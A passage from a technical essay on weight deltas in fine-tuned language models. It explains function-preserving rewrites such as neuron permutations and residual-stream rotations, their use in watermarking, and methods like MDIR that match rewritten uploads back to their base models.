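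Neurons with nearly identical weights also seem to be rare in trained networks, even among neurons that behave alike. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports many neurons that looked like duplicates by their activity, but very few with duplicate weights. In *Find the Lady* (2023), two neurons with similar outputs had weights with a cosine similarity of −0.02, about what unrelated neurons would have.

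### Which model to subtract

A delta has a meaning only relative to the model that somebody subtracted, and the right choice isn't always obvious. Suppose that F is a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-Coder, which is itself a product of continued pretraining from the Qwen2.5 base. Subtracting the older model gives

F − base = (F − Coder) + (Coder − base)

Both terms are in the same coordinates, so using the older ancestor adds a second aligned delta without permuting the first. But the extra term can be much larger than the first. At 7 billion parameters, Wang measured a relative change more than fifty times as large for Coder as for the ordinary instruct model. If F had moved as little from Coder as the instruct model did from its base, the fine-tuning would make up only about 0.03% of the combined delta's squared length. A reader trained on many fine-tunes of Coder could learn to cancel the extra term,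 but Weight-Watch, which examines one model at a time, would mostly detect the effects of Coder's training on code.

The weights and activity of candidate parents can help identify the right one. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) matched the coordinates that all of a model's layers share with those of other models, based on their activity on the same text. All the coordinates of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model, matched the same positions in its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 91.5% for the related Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and 0.2% for the separately trained Qwen2-1.5B. Descendants that have been pruned, deepened or retokenised need further steps before their parent's weights can be subtracted.

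Shared coordinates can also let an adapter trained on one model work on another in the same model tree. Sweeney trained an adapter on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to judge the sentiment of film reviews, then attached it unchanged to the Qwen2.5 base. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 84.4%, and rematching the coordinates first gave 84.5%. Moving an adapter from the base to the Math model raised accuracy only from 63.0% to 65.4%, and rematching didn't help. Alignment lets the delta act on the right coordinates, but the receiving model may still use them differently.

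### Moving a delta to a separately trained base

A base from a separate training run has its own neuron order, so a delta from another base must be reordered to match before it can be added. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) presents TransFusion, a method that does this without data or further training. It matches the old base's weights to the new one's, applies the same reordering to the delta, and adds the result to the new base.

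Ordinary weight matching can mix rows from different attention heads, which changes what the model computes. TransFusion therefore matches attention at two levels. It first uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair whole heads whose query, key and value matrices have similar singular values, since these don't depend on the order of the rows and columns. It then matches individual rows within each pair of heads by their weights.

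Skip connections need separate treatment because they carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output, so both must be in the same order. TransFusion adds a permutation to the skip path to make the orders match. The amount of computation grows with the number of layers times the cube of the model's width, as it does for Git Re-Basin.

Rinaldi and colleagues tested the method on two versions of CLIP (a model that links images and text) that were trained on different datasets. They fine-tuned the first version on four image tasks and moved each delta to the second. The table shows the second version's original accuracy and the change in percentage points after adding the delta.

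| Task | New base | Raw delta | Git Re-Basin | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 49.02% | −7.62 | +0.95 | +4.95 |
| Textures (DTD) | 47.50% | −0.15 | −0.91 | +0.21 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43.42% | −5.39 | +0.76 | +1.10 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 45.97% | −22.00 | +0.79 | +3.64 |

Without rematching, the delta made the new model worse on every task. The raw EuroSAT delta also lowered the score on an unrelated image test by 16 points, while the rematched one lowered it by less than 0.1. When ten labeled images per class were used to set the delta's strength in each layer, the rematched SVHN delta raised the score by 10.5 points, while the raw one still lowered it by 16.

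Most of the benefit of fine-tuning was nevertheless lost in the transfer. The original fine-tunes scored well above 95% on every task except DTD, where the score was only 75%. Rinaldi and colleagues attribute the small gain on DTD to that weak starting point. On EuroSAT, where TransFusion had its best image result, the transfer closed only about a ninth of the gap between the new base's score and 95%.

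A better search for permutations may not recover much more. Two separately trained heads can differ by any invertible S, and TransFusion searches only over reorderings. The two models may also lack matching coordinates altogether. Sweeney fitted a permutation between the shared coordinates of Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and it predicted activity on new text worse than a constant would have (R² of −0.74). A rotation that could mix all the coordinates reached an R² of only 0.15.

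## How an uploader could rewrite weights without changing the model's behaviour

Ordinary training leaves a fine-tune in its base's coordinates, but the uploader can change them afterwards. A short script can reorder, rescale or rotate the weights without changing the model's behaviour. This doesn't affect people who only run the model, but anyone who subtracts the base's weights gets a delta with many differences that training didn't make.

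Such rewrites have legitimate uses, so a rewritten file is not in itself evidence that someone wanted to hide something. Tools such as SliceGPT, QuaRot and SpinQuant rotate a model's internal coordinates to make the model easier to compress, because rounding does less damage in some coordinates than in others. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B briefly and then rounded its weights to 4 bits. With rotations learned during the fine-tuning, the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) on a short Wikipedia sample was 5.45, compared with 13.22 without them.

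Rewriting also seems to be rare, at least inside attention heads. Zhang and Goldstein report that the heads are in their original form in almost all real cases, including every model in LeaFBench, a benchmark for tracing copied models.

### The rewrites a transformer allows

In most current language models, a layer of hidden neurons computes

W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each attention head has query, key, value and output matrices Q, K, V and O. The vector x comes from the residual stream, the list of numbers that runs through the whole network and to which every layer adds its result. Before a layer reads the stream, a normalization step brings the vector to a standard length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The list of gains is γ.

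In the table, P is a permutation matrix, D is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, S and T are any invertible matrices, and U is a rotation or reflection. Attention matrices multiply row vectors, as in the previous section, so the last two rows of the table put the transposed factor on the other side.

| What changes | Rewrite | Why the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the hidden neurons | W_gate → P W_gate, W_up → P W_up, W_down → W_down Pᵀ | σ and ⊙ treat every neuron alike |
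| Scale of the up and down matrices | W_up → D W_up, W_down → W_down D⁻¹ | A neuron's output is proportional to its up value |
| Order of the attention heads | Q, K, V and O of head i move together to position j | The layer adds up the heads' results |
| Query-key basis | Q → QS, K → K(S⁻¹)ᵀ | Only the product QKᵀ matters |
| Value-output basis | V → VT, O → T⁻¹O | Only the product VO matters |
| Scale of the normalization | γ → Dγ, and W → W D⁻¹ for every matrix that reads the result | The factors cancel |
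| Coordinates of the residual stream | W → W Uᵀ for matrices that read the stream, W → U W for those that write to it | UᵀU is the identity, and normalization commutes with U |

*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) proves that the three reorderings and the two changes of basis leave the function of a complete language model unchanged. The proof covers a plain version of the architecture, without gates or rotary position embeddings. The paper also includes a reordering of the vocabulary, which preserves behavior only if the uploader renumbers the tokenizer's word list to match. It mentions the normalization scale and some rescalings of neurons as further symmetries beyond those it lists. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives the same formulas for attention heads.

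An uploader can reorder hidden neurons without changing the model's behaviour, but can't rotate them. As Bento and Seabra explain, a rotation mixes the neurons' values, and applying σ to a mixture differs from mixing the results of σ. The same problem arises with the entrywise product ⊙. A compression tool can still rotate these values, but the model must then perform part of the rotation every time it runs, so changing the weight file alone isn't enough.

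How an uploader can rescale weights depends on the activation function. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, multiply a layer's first matrix by a number e and its second by 1/e. With ReLU, this leaves the layer's output unchanged for any positive e. Most gated layers instead use SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Scaling SiLU's input doesn't scale its output by the same factor. For example, doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output from 0.73 to 1.76 instead of 1.46. The factor therefore has to go on the up matrix, where it can also be negative.

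Grouped-query attention, which many current models use to save memory, restricts the attention rewrites. Several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so a query head can't move to another group without losing the keys and values it was trained with. An uploader can still reorder whole groups, and the query heads within each group. For 32 query heads in eight groups of four, this leaves 8! × (4!)⁸, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, orderings instead of 32!, or about 3 × 10³⁵. The query heads in a group must also share their changes of basis, S and T, so the layer has eight free choices of each instead of 32. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* derives this for S, and Bento and Seabra derive it for T.

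### Rotating the residual stream

A rewrite of the hidden neurons can differ from layer to layer, but a rewrite of the residual stream has to be the same everywhere, because each layer adds its result to the vector that arrived from the layers before. If that vector is Ux instead of x, a layer with rewritten matrices computes

Ux + U W_out σ(W_in UᵀU x) = U(x + W_out σ(W_in x))

The rotation U cancels before the activation σ and is applied again after it, so U doesn't have to commute with σ. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this derivation, which goes back to the work on SliceGPT. The uploader also rotates the input embeddings and undoes it in the output matrix.

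The normalization step determines which matrices U are possible. Most current language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before or after RMSNorm gives the same result. Zhang and Goldstein prove that rotations and reflections are the only matrices with this property.

The gains restrict U because multiplying each coordinate by its own number doesn't commute with mixing the coordinates. Sweeney shows that if the gains are distinct and remain as separate factors, U can only reorder coordinates and flip their signs. This restriction applied in full to five public models, where no two coordinates had the same gains in every normalization step. But if an uploader first multiplies the gains into the matrices that follow them and sets the gains to 1, U can be any rotation without changing the model's behaviour.

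This step is harder to hide in some models. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output. Multiplying the last normalization's gains into the output matrix would make the two differ, so the file would have to contain a second large matrix.

Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This removes the stream's component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so that direction is special. The uploader can therefore reorder the coordinates and flip all their signs together, but can't flip signs separately. Before applying a general rotation, the uploader again has to prepare the model, here by moving the subtraction into the neighboring matrices, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

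### What rotary position embeddings forbid

A query-key change of basis cancels only if nothing comes between Q and Kᵀ. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which most current language models use to represent word order, put something there. They divide a head's columns into pairs and turn each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. Comparing tokens at two positions then gives x Q R Kᵀ yᵀ, where R is a rotation that depends on the distance between them. After a change of basis, the comparison becomes

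x Q S R S⁻¹ Kᵀ yᵀ

For the result to stay the same at every distance, S must commute with every R.

Suppose that S doubles the first column of a pair and leaves the second unchanged. At distance zero, R is the identity and the doubling cancels. At a distance where R is a quarter turn, the product of the query's first coordinate and the key's second doubles, while the product of the query's second coordinate and the key's first halves. The head would respond differently to tokens at that distance, so the rewrite would change the model's behavior.

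Only matrices that rotate and scale each pair as a whole commute with all of RoPE's rotations. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove that if two RoPE attention layers compute the same function, their weights differ only by the order of the heads, a rotation and scaling of each query-key pair, and an invertible change of the value-output basis. The theorem requires the matrices to have full rank and all heads to differ, which is almost always true. It also rules out reordering the columns within a head's queries and keys, since each pair rotates at its own rate. The older sinusoidal method adds position information to the layer's input, and it allows all three attention rewrites in the table (head order, query-key basis and value-output basis).

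Some newer models also normalize their queries and keys. Zhang and Goldstein find that sign flips are the only length-preserving changes of basis compatible with both this normalization and RoPE. The two columns of a pair have to flip together, because flipping only one would reverse the direction of the pair's rotation.

RoPE doesn't affect the value-output pair. A head takes a weighted average of value vectors and then multiplies it by O. Averaging commutes with any change of basis T, so an uploader can apply T to the values and undo it in O without changing the head's output. The uploader therefore has more freedom to rewrite the value and output weights than any other part of a modern attention layer.

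### How far a rewrite moves the delta

Multiplying weights by a fixed matrix acts separately on the base's part and on what training added. Sweeney states this for reorderings and sign flips of the residual stream, and it holds for the other rewrites too. (Multiplying the gains into a neighboring matrix is an exception, because fine-tuning may have changed both.) For reordered neurons, subtracting the base leaves the sum from the toy example:

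P(W + Δ) − W = PΔ + (P − I)W

The squared length of the false term is

|(P − I)W|² = |PW|² + |W|² − 2⟨PW, W⟩ = 2|W|² − 2⟨PW, W⟩

The last product compares each neuron with the one that took its place. Unrelated neurons are almost at right angles, and a random reordering leaves only one neuron in place on average, so this product is close to zero. The false term is therefore about √2 (1.41) times as long as W. The cosine between Wang's shuffled block and the instruct version was 0.002, which fits this estimate.

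The table compares the false term with the delta of Qwen2.5-7B and with the smallest and largest deltas that Wang measured among eight pairs of base and instruct models.

| Model | True delta, relative to W | False term, relative to true delta | True delta's share of the squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.006 | 236 | 0.002% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | 94 | 0.011% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.156 | 9 | 1.2% |

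These ratios are approximate because Wang's figures are averages over all the weights in a block, while reordering the neurons affects only three matrices. A shuffle hides light fine-tuning more thoroughly than heavy fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose delta is 0.831 times as long as the base's weights, the false term would be only 1.7 times as long as the true one.

Swapping even two neurons can add a large error to the delta. If all n neurons have equally long weight vectors at right angles to one another, the swap adds a false term 2/√n times as long as W. With the 18,944 neurons in a layer of Qwen2.5-7B, that is 0.0145 times the length of W, almost as long as the entire true delta. Each swapped neuron would appear to have changed by 1.41 times its own length, but the rest of the delta would still be correct.

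Different rewrites corrupt different deltas. Shuffling the hidden neurons leaves the deltas of the attention matrices and embeddings intact, but rewriting the residual stream affects nearly every matrix, because nearly all of them read from it or write to it. Randomly reordering or rotating the stream adds a false term to their deltas, with a norm about 1.41 times that of the weights. Flipping the signs of half the stream's coordinates adds a term of about the same size, because half of the weights change by twice their own size and the rest don't change.

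Sweeney tested how such a rewrite affects merging, using two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one trained to classify news articles by topic and the other to classify reviews. Averaging their weights gave a model that classified 91.2% of the news articles correctly. Sweeney then randomly reordered the dimensions of one fine-tune's residual stream and flipped some of their signs, which didn't change what that fine-tune computed. Averaging the weights now gave a model that classified only 27.0% of the articles correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four topics.

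Anyone who knows P can recover the true delta by undoing the reordering before subtracting. The difficulty lies in finding P.

### Why the upload format matters

A full weight file can hold any of these rewrites, but a LoRA adapter is much more limited. If the user attaches it to their own copy of the base, the adapter's product BA must supply the entire difference from that base, including the false term. The rank of BA (its number of independent directions) is at most the adapter's inner dimension r.

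The rank of a reordering follows from its cycles. A cycle is a set of positions that pass their neurons around in a ring, and a neuron that stays in place is a cycle of one. (P − I)v is zero exactly when v has the same value at every position in each cycle. There is one free value per cycle, so for n neurons

rank(P − I) = n − (number of cycles)

In the three-neuron toy network, the permutation that swaps neurons 1 and 2 has two cycles, so the rank is 3 − 2 = 1. Consistent with this, the rows of the false term in the incoming weights are (−0.70, 1.30), (0.70, −1.30) and (0, 0).

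A random permutation P of 18,944 neurons has about ten cycles on average, so P − I has a rank of about 18,934. Because W_up has 3,584 columns, the false term (P − I)W_up has a rank of at most 3,584. An adapter with r = 16 can't come close to that rank. Even if it encoded only a reordering, it could represent at most 16 separate swaps, involving 32 neurons. Adding those swaps to an ordinary rank-16 fine-tune would generally require rank 32, and the gate, up and down adapters would all have to encode the same swaps.

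This argument rules out only large reorderings. Rescaling k neurons changes the weights by a matrix of rank at most k. A change of basis S changes them by a matrix whose rank is at most that of S − I, which can be as low as 1. A low-rank adapter can therefore contain small versions of several rewrites, and swapping two neurons is enough to double the squared length of a small delta.

The limit also assumes that the uploader doesn't supply the base. Someone could publish a reordered base with an adapter that fits it. If the original adapter for W_up is BA, the new one is (PB)A, which has the same rank. Sweeney tested this with an adapter that taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The table shows the results of randomly reordering and sign-flipping the base's residual stream.

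| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original base with its adapter | 94.5% |
| Rewritten base without an adapter | 52.5% |
| Rewritten base with the unchanged adapter | 62.2% |
| Rewritten base with the adapter rewritten to match | 94.4% |

The unchanged adapter kept only 23% of its benefit, so an adapter that works well on a trusted copy of the base is probably mostly in that copy's coordinates.

Many uploaders merge an adapter into the base and publish the full weights W + BA. If they do nothing else, subtracting the base recovers BA up to rounding. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, each number keeps eight significant binary digits, so rounding adds an error of roughly 0.15% of the weights' length. If the delta's length is 1.5% of the weights' length, the error is about a tenth as long as the delta. The error is spread over thousands of directions, so keeping only the r largest components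 of the singular value decomposition removes most of it.

But merging also removes the adapter's protection. If the uploader shuffles the neurons after merging, the difference between the merged weights and the base has a rank in the thousands, so a reader can no longer tell directly from the file that the fine-tuning was low-rank.

### Rewrites as a watermark

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, use the same symmetries to help a model's owner trace leaks. In their scenario, a company gives each customer a differently rewritten copy of its model. The choice of rewrites encodes the customer's identity, so that the company can identify who leaked a copy.

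For each type of rewrite in each layer, the company draws 256 random versions in advance and applies one of them. The choice encodes one byte. To read that byte from a leaked copy, the company applies all 256 versions to the original weights and finds which result is closest to the leaked weights.

Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which has 32 layers and uses RoPE. They reordered heads and neurons, rotated the query-key pairs, and rescaled the normalization gains by random factors between 0.1 and 10. To measure fidelity, they fed 1,000 text sequences of 256 tokens to the original and rewritten models and counted how often the most likely next token differed. They also measured how many bytes they could still read after rounding the weights to 3 bits.

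| Rewrite | Bytes encoded | Next-token predictions that changed | Bytes read after 3-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering heads and neurons | 64 | 0.20% | 100% |
| Turning query-key pairs | 32 | 0.18% | 100% |
| Rescaling | 64 | 0.24% | 100% |
| All three | 160 | 1.77% | 99.4% |

The predictions changed only because computers round numbers. Reordering keeps every stored weight the same but changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which slightly affects the rounded total. Turning and rescaling also produce new weights that have to be rounded to 16 bits. The effect of all three together was nearly three times the sum of their separate effects.

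Small errors like these can still change the wording of a long answer. If 0.2% of next-token predictions differ and the differences are evenly spread, two copies that always choose the most likely token have an even chance of diverging within about 350 tokens. After that, each continues from its own text. The predictions that change should mostly be ones where two plausible tokens had nearly equal probabilities, so diverging doesn't mean the rewritten model is worse.

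At higher precision, the errors almost disappear. Sweeney applied random rewrites of the residual stream to seven models using 32-bit numbers. The largest change in any logit, the raw score a model gives to a possible output, was 0.000128. By contrast, flipping the signs of separate coordinates in GPT-2, which isn't a valid rewrite for a model with LayerNorm, changed the logits by as much as 105.8.

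The watermark also survived further training. Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned one marked model for each row of the table, for three passes over an instruction dataset, and then read every byte of the watermark correctly. They could still read every byte after setting the smallest half of the weights to zero. The reorderings should survive fine-tuning because fine-tuning keeps the neuron order of the starting weights.

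Rewriting also takes little compute. On two processors without a graphics card, reordering the 7-billion-parameter model took 3.5 seconds, and reordering a 70-billion-parameter model took 37.1 seconds.

The method's weakness is that customers can rewrite the weights too. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the scheme can apply new rewrites and erase the identity without harming the model. The company could still show that the model was an unauthorized copy, but not who had leaked it. Guo and colleagues therefore designed a later watermark that changes some of the embeddings themselves, using values computed from QKᵀ, which a query-key change of basis does not change.

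## Matching a rewritten upload back to its base

Recovering the true delta from a shuffled upload requires finding the reordering P that the uploader applied. This is much easier than matching two independently trained networks, because every shuffled neuron still has a near-copy in the base. The instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B differs from its base by about 1.5% of the weights' norm, so a typical neuron's incoming weights have a cosine of about 0.9999 with those of the base neuron they came from. By chance, the largest cosine with any other base neuron would be about 0.07. Neurons in separately trained networks may have no such counterpart, and then the best match is hardly better than the next best.

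The NP-hardness of matching whole networks also matters less here, because the hidden neurons of different layers in a transformer connect only through the residual stream. If the uploader left the stream's coordinates unchanged, each layer is a separate assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly. If the uploader rewrote the stream too, an auditor has to recover its coordinates first. The auditor can start from the embeddings, because each embedding row belongs to a known token.

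Comparing the files without matching them first doesn't work. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), shuffling the hidden neurons in public fine-tunes of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lowered the cosine between fine-tune and base by 0.93 to 0.99. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), reordering also lowered the similarity scores from a method that compares parameters directly, especially when the reordering affected the residual stream.

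### Recovering a reordering in the toy network

In the toy example, the uploader swapped neurons 1 and 2 of the fine-tune. The table gives the cosine between each uploaded neuron's incoming weights and those of each base neuron.

| | Base neuron 1 | Base neuron 2 | Base neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded neuron 1 | −0.124 | 1.000 | 0.179 |
| Uploaded neuron 2 | 1.000 | −0.097 | −0.998 |
| Uploaded neuron 3 | −0.999 | 0.149 | 1.000 |

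Linear assignment pairs uploaded neuron 1 with base neuron 2, 2 with 1, and 3 with 3, for a total of 3.000. The next best pairing gives 1.328, and the order in the file gives 0.779. Moving the neurons and their outgoing weights back and subtracting the base gives exactly the delta of the unswapped fine-tune: (0.02, 0.00) → 0.00, (0.00, 0.05) → 0.05 and (0.00, −0.01) → 0.00.

Cosines ignore length, so the match would be the same if the uploader had also multiplied some neurons' incoming weights by positive numbers. For a layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the table would have about 359 million entries. As a shortcut for large tables, Zhang and Goldstein suggest taking the largest entry in each row and checking whether the choices form a valid permutation. The choices nearly always should form one when every neuron has a near-copy.

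Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use this procedure in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* to undo shuffles that model owners apply to stop others from merging their models. (This is a different team from the Guo and colleagues who designed the watermark.) The paper proves that the assignment recovers the exact reordering if the delta is shorter than half the distance between the base's weights and their nearest reordered version.

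This condition is strict for a wide layer, although Guo and colleagues consider it easy to meet. If n neurons have equal lengths and are at right angles, the nearest reordering swaps two of them, and the condition requires a relative change below 1/√n. For the 18,944 neurons in a layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the limit is 0.0073, about half the change that Wang measured. The half-distance condition applies to each neuron separately and allows a relative change of about 0.71 if the change is spread evenly across the neurons. So matching should work on Qwen2.5-7B even though the new theorem doesn't cover it.

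### MDIR, step by step

MDIR (Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction) is Zhang and Goldstein's method for detecting reused weights, and it can also handle a rewritten residual stream. It never runs the models, and it compares one pair of matrices at a time:

1. Take the embeddings E of the base and E′ of the upload, keep the tokens that both vocabularies contain, and compute the product E′ᵀE. This has one row and one column for each of the stream's n coordinates.
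2. Compute the product's orthogonal factor Ũ by taking its singular value decomposition and replacing every singular value with 1. Ũ is the rotation or reflection that brings the base's embeddings closest to the upload's.
3. Use linear assignment to find the permutation P closest to Ũ. The score t is the sum of the entries of Ũ that P selects, which is the trace of PŨᵀ.
4. Calculate the p-value as n!·e^(−t²/2).
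5. If the p-value is small, accept P as the reordering of the stream. Otherwise, keep Ũ as a general rotation.
6. Undo the result in the other matrices, then repeat the procedure on each layer's queries, keys, values and hidden neurons.

The p-value assumes that Ũ would be a uniformly random orthogonal matrix if the models were unrelated. Its score against any one permutation would then roughly follow a standard normal distribution, and the chance of exceeding t would be about e^(−t²/2). The factor n! corrects for searching all n! permutations. For a model with 896 coordinates, the p-value drops below 1 only when t exceeds about 102, while two identical models score 896. The formula leaves out an unknown constant, so the p-values are approximate.

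Step 3 considers only plain permutations, so it can fail if an uploader also flips signs. If half the coordinates are flipped, the other half still give a score of n/2. That score is overwhelmingly significant, so MDIR would accept a permutation that is wrong for the flipped half. Matching on absolute values and then reading off the signs should fix this. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge more generally that their current method might miss some combinations of rewrites.

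### What MDIR recovered

MDIR separated related from unrelated models on LeaFBench with an accuracy and an AUROC of 1.000. The best of four other methods scored 0.996 and 0.995. Any cutoff between 0.001 and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ gave MDIR the same classifications. But the benchmark tests ancestry, and none of its models had rewritten attention heads, so the result gives little evidence of whether MDIR can recover rewritten weights.

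The noise test better shows how much damage the method tolerates. Noise was raised to three times the level that had reduced two models to near-chance performance, which left a cosine of only 0.32 between the old and new embeddings. The method's score was still 98% of its maximum for Qwen3-0.6B and 93% for Llama-3.2-3B. An uploader who added noise to hide the order would therefore destroy the model long before hiding it.

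Replacing all the embeddings hides an upload's base model only briefly. Zhang and Goldstein retrained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a new vocabulary, starting the new embeddings at zero, and tracked the match to the base model during training.

| Tokens of training | Score (maximum 896) | Coordinates matched to their old positions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 billion | 94.5 | 110 | Not significant |
| 3.28 billion | 179.6 | 828 | 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ |
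| 4.82 billion | 254.6 | 896 | 10⁻¹¹⁸¹³ |
| 12.05 billion | 325.9 | 896 | 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ |

The early failure concerns only the embeddings. The other layers were trained too, but they started from their old weights, so comparing those layers would probably have revealed the relationship early in the run.

MDIR detects a shared random initialization as well as shared training. Zhang and Goldstein trained four models with 291 million parameters, using two random seeds and two datasets. MDIR linked the models that shared a seed but not those with different seeds, even when they were trained on the same data.

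### Matching the two halves of a neuron separately

Zhu and colleagues designed a second, robust test for uploads that someone may have rewritten on purpose. Their exact test, described earlier, looks for neurons that are still in their original positions, so shuffling the neurons defeats it. The robust test relies on the gate row and up row of each neuron in a gated layer, because an uploader generally can't move one without the other unless they change the model's behavior.

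The test runs the same text through both models and records the outputs of each neuron's gate row and up row for every token. It matches the neurons of the two models once by their gate values and once by their up values, then calculates the rank correlation between the two matchings. If the upload is a shuffled relative of the base, both matchings should recover the same shuffle. With three neurons, for example, both might give the order 2, 1, 3. For unrelated models, the gate values might give 3, 1, 2 and the up values 2, 1, 3.

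On the robust test, all 69 related pairs among the 21 Llama-architecture models scored below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. Zhu and colleagues then reordered, rotated and rescaled the weights of Llama 2 and two of its fine-tunes without changing the models' outputs. The robust test still scored these altered models below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ against the original Llama 2. The test that relies on neurons keeping their original positions gave p-values from 0.52 to 0.77, as it would for unrelated models.

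They also replaced the neurons entirely in each of the 32 layers of Vicuna-7B, a fine-tune of Llama 2. Each replacement was a new hidden layer with random starting weights and twice as many neurons, trained for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old layer's outputs on random inputs. When they compared each replacement with the same layer of Llama 2, 31 of the 32 scored between 10⁻¹⁷⁴ and 10⁻⁶¹⁴. The remaining one, which was the only one that failed to learn the old layer's outputs well, scored 10⁻²⁶.

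This result is surprising because the new neurons shared no starting weights with the old ones. Training the new layer to closely imitate the old layer's outputs was apparently enough to produce similar neurons. A match by activity therefore doesn't prove that the uploader copied and shuffled the weights, or guarantee that matched neurons are close enough for subtraction to give a small delta.

The robust test's scores aren't exact p-values, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. They were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs, but no theorem guarantees this. Two separately trained models could learn some of the same neurons, and the gate and up matchings would then agree even without shared ancestry. In the pair of OLMo models that shared training data but not starting weights, the score fell from 0.81 after 100 million tokens to 0.03 after 18 billion. This one low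 score could easily be chance, but it would be worth checking whether the decline continues with longer training.

The test can be adapted to layers without gates by training a gated layer to imitate each one. With this change, GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes scored 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ on their first layer, while three unrelated pairs scored between 0.36 and 0.77.

### Exact reorderings and fitted rotations

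A reordering is discrete, so an auditor who finds the right one can undo it and recover the true delta exactly, apart from any rounding in the file. But the auditor has to estimate a rotation, rescaling or other change of basis from weights that fine-tuning also changed, so the estimate will generally include some of the change made by fine-tuning.

Guo and colleagues derive how much is lost when the auditor allows any invertible matrix. They choose the matrix T that brings the rewritten weights closest to the base by least squares. If the true delta is Δ, the recovered weights are

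W + Δ − ΠΔ

where Π is the projection onto the column space of the fine-tuned matrix. The method therefore removes the part of the delta that lies in that space. For a tall, thin matrix this may be a small part. But if the matrix is square and invertible, Π is the identity, the whole delta disappears, and the "recovered" fine-tune is just the base.

The table shows how much of a small delta in a random direction each kind of fit would absorb. Each figure comes from comparing the number of free parameters in the fit with the number of weights.

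| What the auditor fits | Weights used for the fit | Share of the delta's squared length absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| The correct reordering | Any | None |
| One scale per neuron | 3,584 incoming weights per neuron | 0.03% |
| A rotation of 1,024 stream coordinates | 151,936 token embeddings | 0.3% |
| Any invertible change of basis in one head | A 3,584 by 128 query matrix | 3.6% |
| A rotation | A large square matrix | About 50% |
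| Any invertible matrix | A square matrix | 100% |

Zhang and Goldstein's noise test agrees with the third row. Their scores for Qwen3-0.6B imply that the fitted rotation absorbed about 0.4% of the noise. But real deltas aren't random, so a fit could absorb more or less than the table suggests.

Rounding a fitted rotation to the nearest permutation removes this error when the true rewrite was a permutation. At the end of the retokenization run, the permutation was correct for all 896 coordinates, but the selected entries of Ũ averaged only 0.36 (a total score of 325.9). Realigning the weights with Ũ itself would have added a false term about 1.13 times as long as the weights, nearly as bad as a random shuffle.

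The result also depends on whether the auditor corrects both matrices of a pair together. In the toy network, suppose the auditor wrongly suspects that the uploader rescaled neuron 1. Multiplying its incoming weights by 0.984 brings them closest to the base's, and dividing the outgoing weight by 0.984 keeps the function unchanged. The neuron's delta then changes from (0.02, 0.00) → 0.00 to about (0.004, 0.008) → 0.010, so part of the change has moved from the incoming weights to the outgoing one. Guo and colleagues fit the query, key, value and output matrices separately, so their corrections need not cancel, and the recovered model can behave differently from the upload.

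Their experiments don't measure this loss directly. They took CLIP models fine-tuned for eight image tasks, rewrote one model at a time, merged it with the other seven, and tested the merged model on the rewritten model's task. Average accuracy was 67.2% without rewriting, 5.1% after a defense called MergeLock changed the attention bases, and 66.4% after recovery. But high accuracy doesn't require the full delta. To counter another defense, MergeBarrier, they replaced all the fine-tuned hidden layers with the base's. This discarded that part of the delta, but accuracy was still 60.8%.

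Recovery depends on the delta being small, so an uploader can resist it by enlarging the delta. Guo and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes the attention weights away from the base. The fine-tunes' accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%, but the accuracy of a model merged after the recovery step was now 27.4%.

A good fit alone doesn't show that two models are related. When Zhu and colleagues tried to undo rotations by least squares, they found matrices that aligned independent models too, and considered the approach unreliable. The shape of the matrix probably explains much of the difference from MDIR. The best rotation between two unrelated random square matrices gives a cosine of about 0.75, but between two unrelated random embedding tables with 151,936 rows and 896 columns it gives only about 0.07, because a rotation has far too few free parameters to fit that many rows. An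 auditor could also fit the rotation on half of the tokens and check it on the rest.

The value-output basis remains a problem because it can change by any invertible matrix, while MDIR searches for the best rotation. Zhang and Goldstein say their method doesn't guarantee recovery in this case.

### Descendants with a different shape

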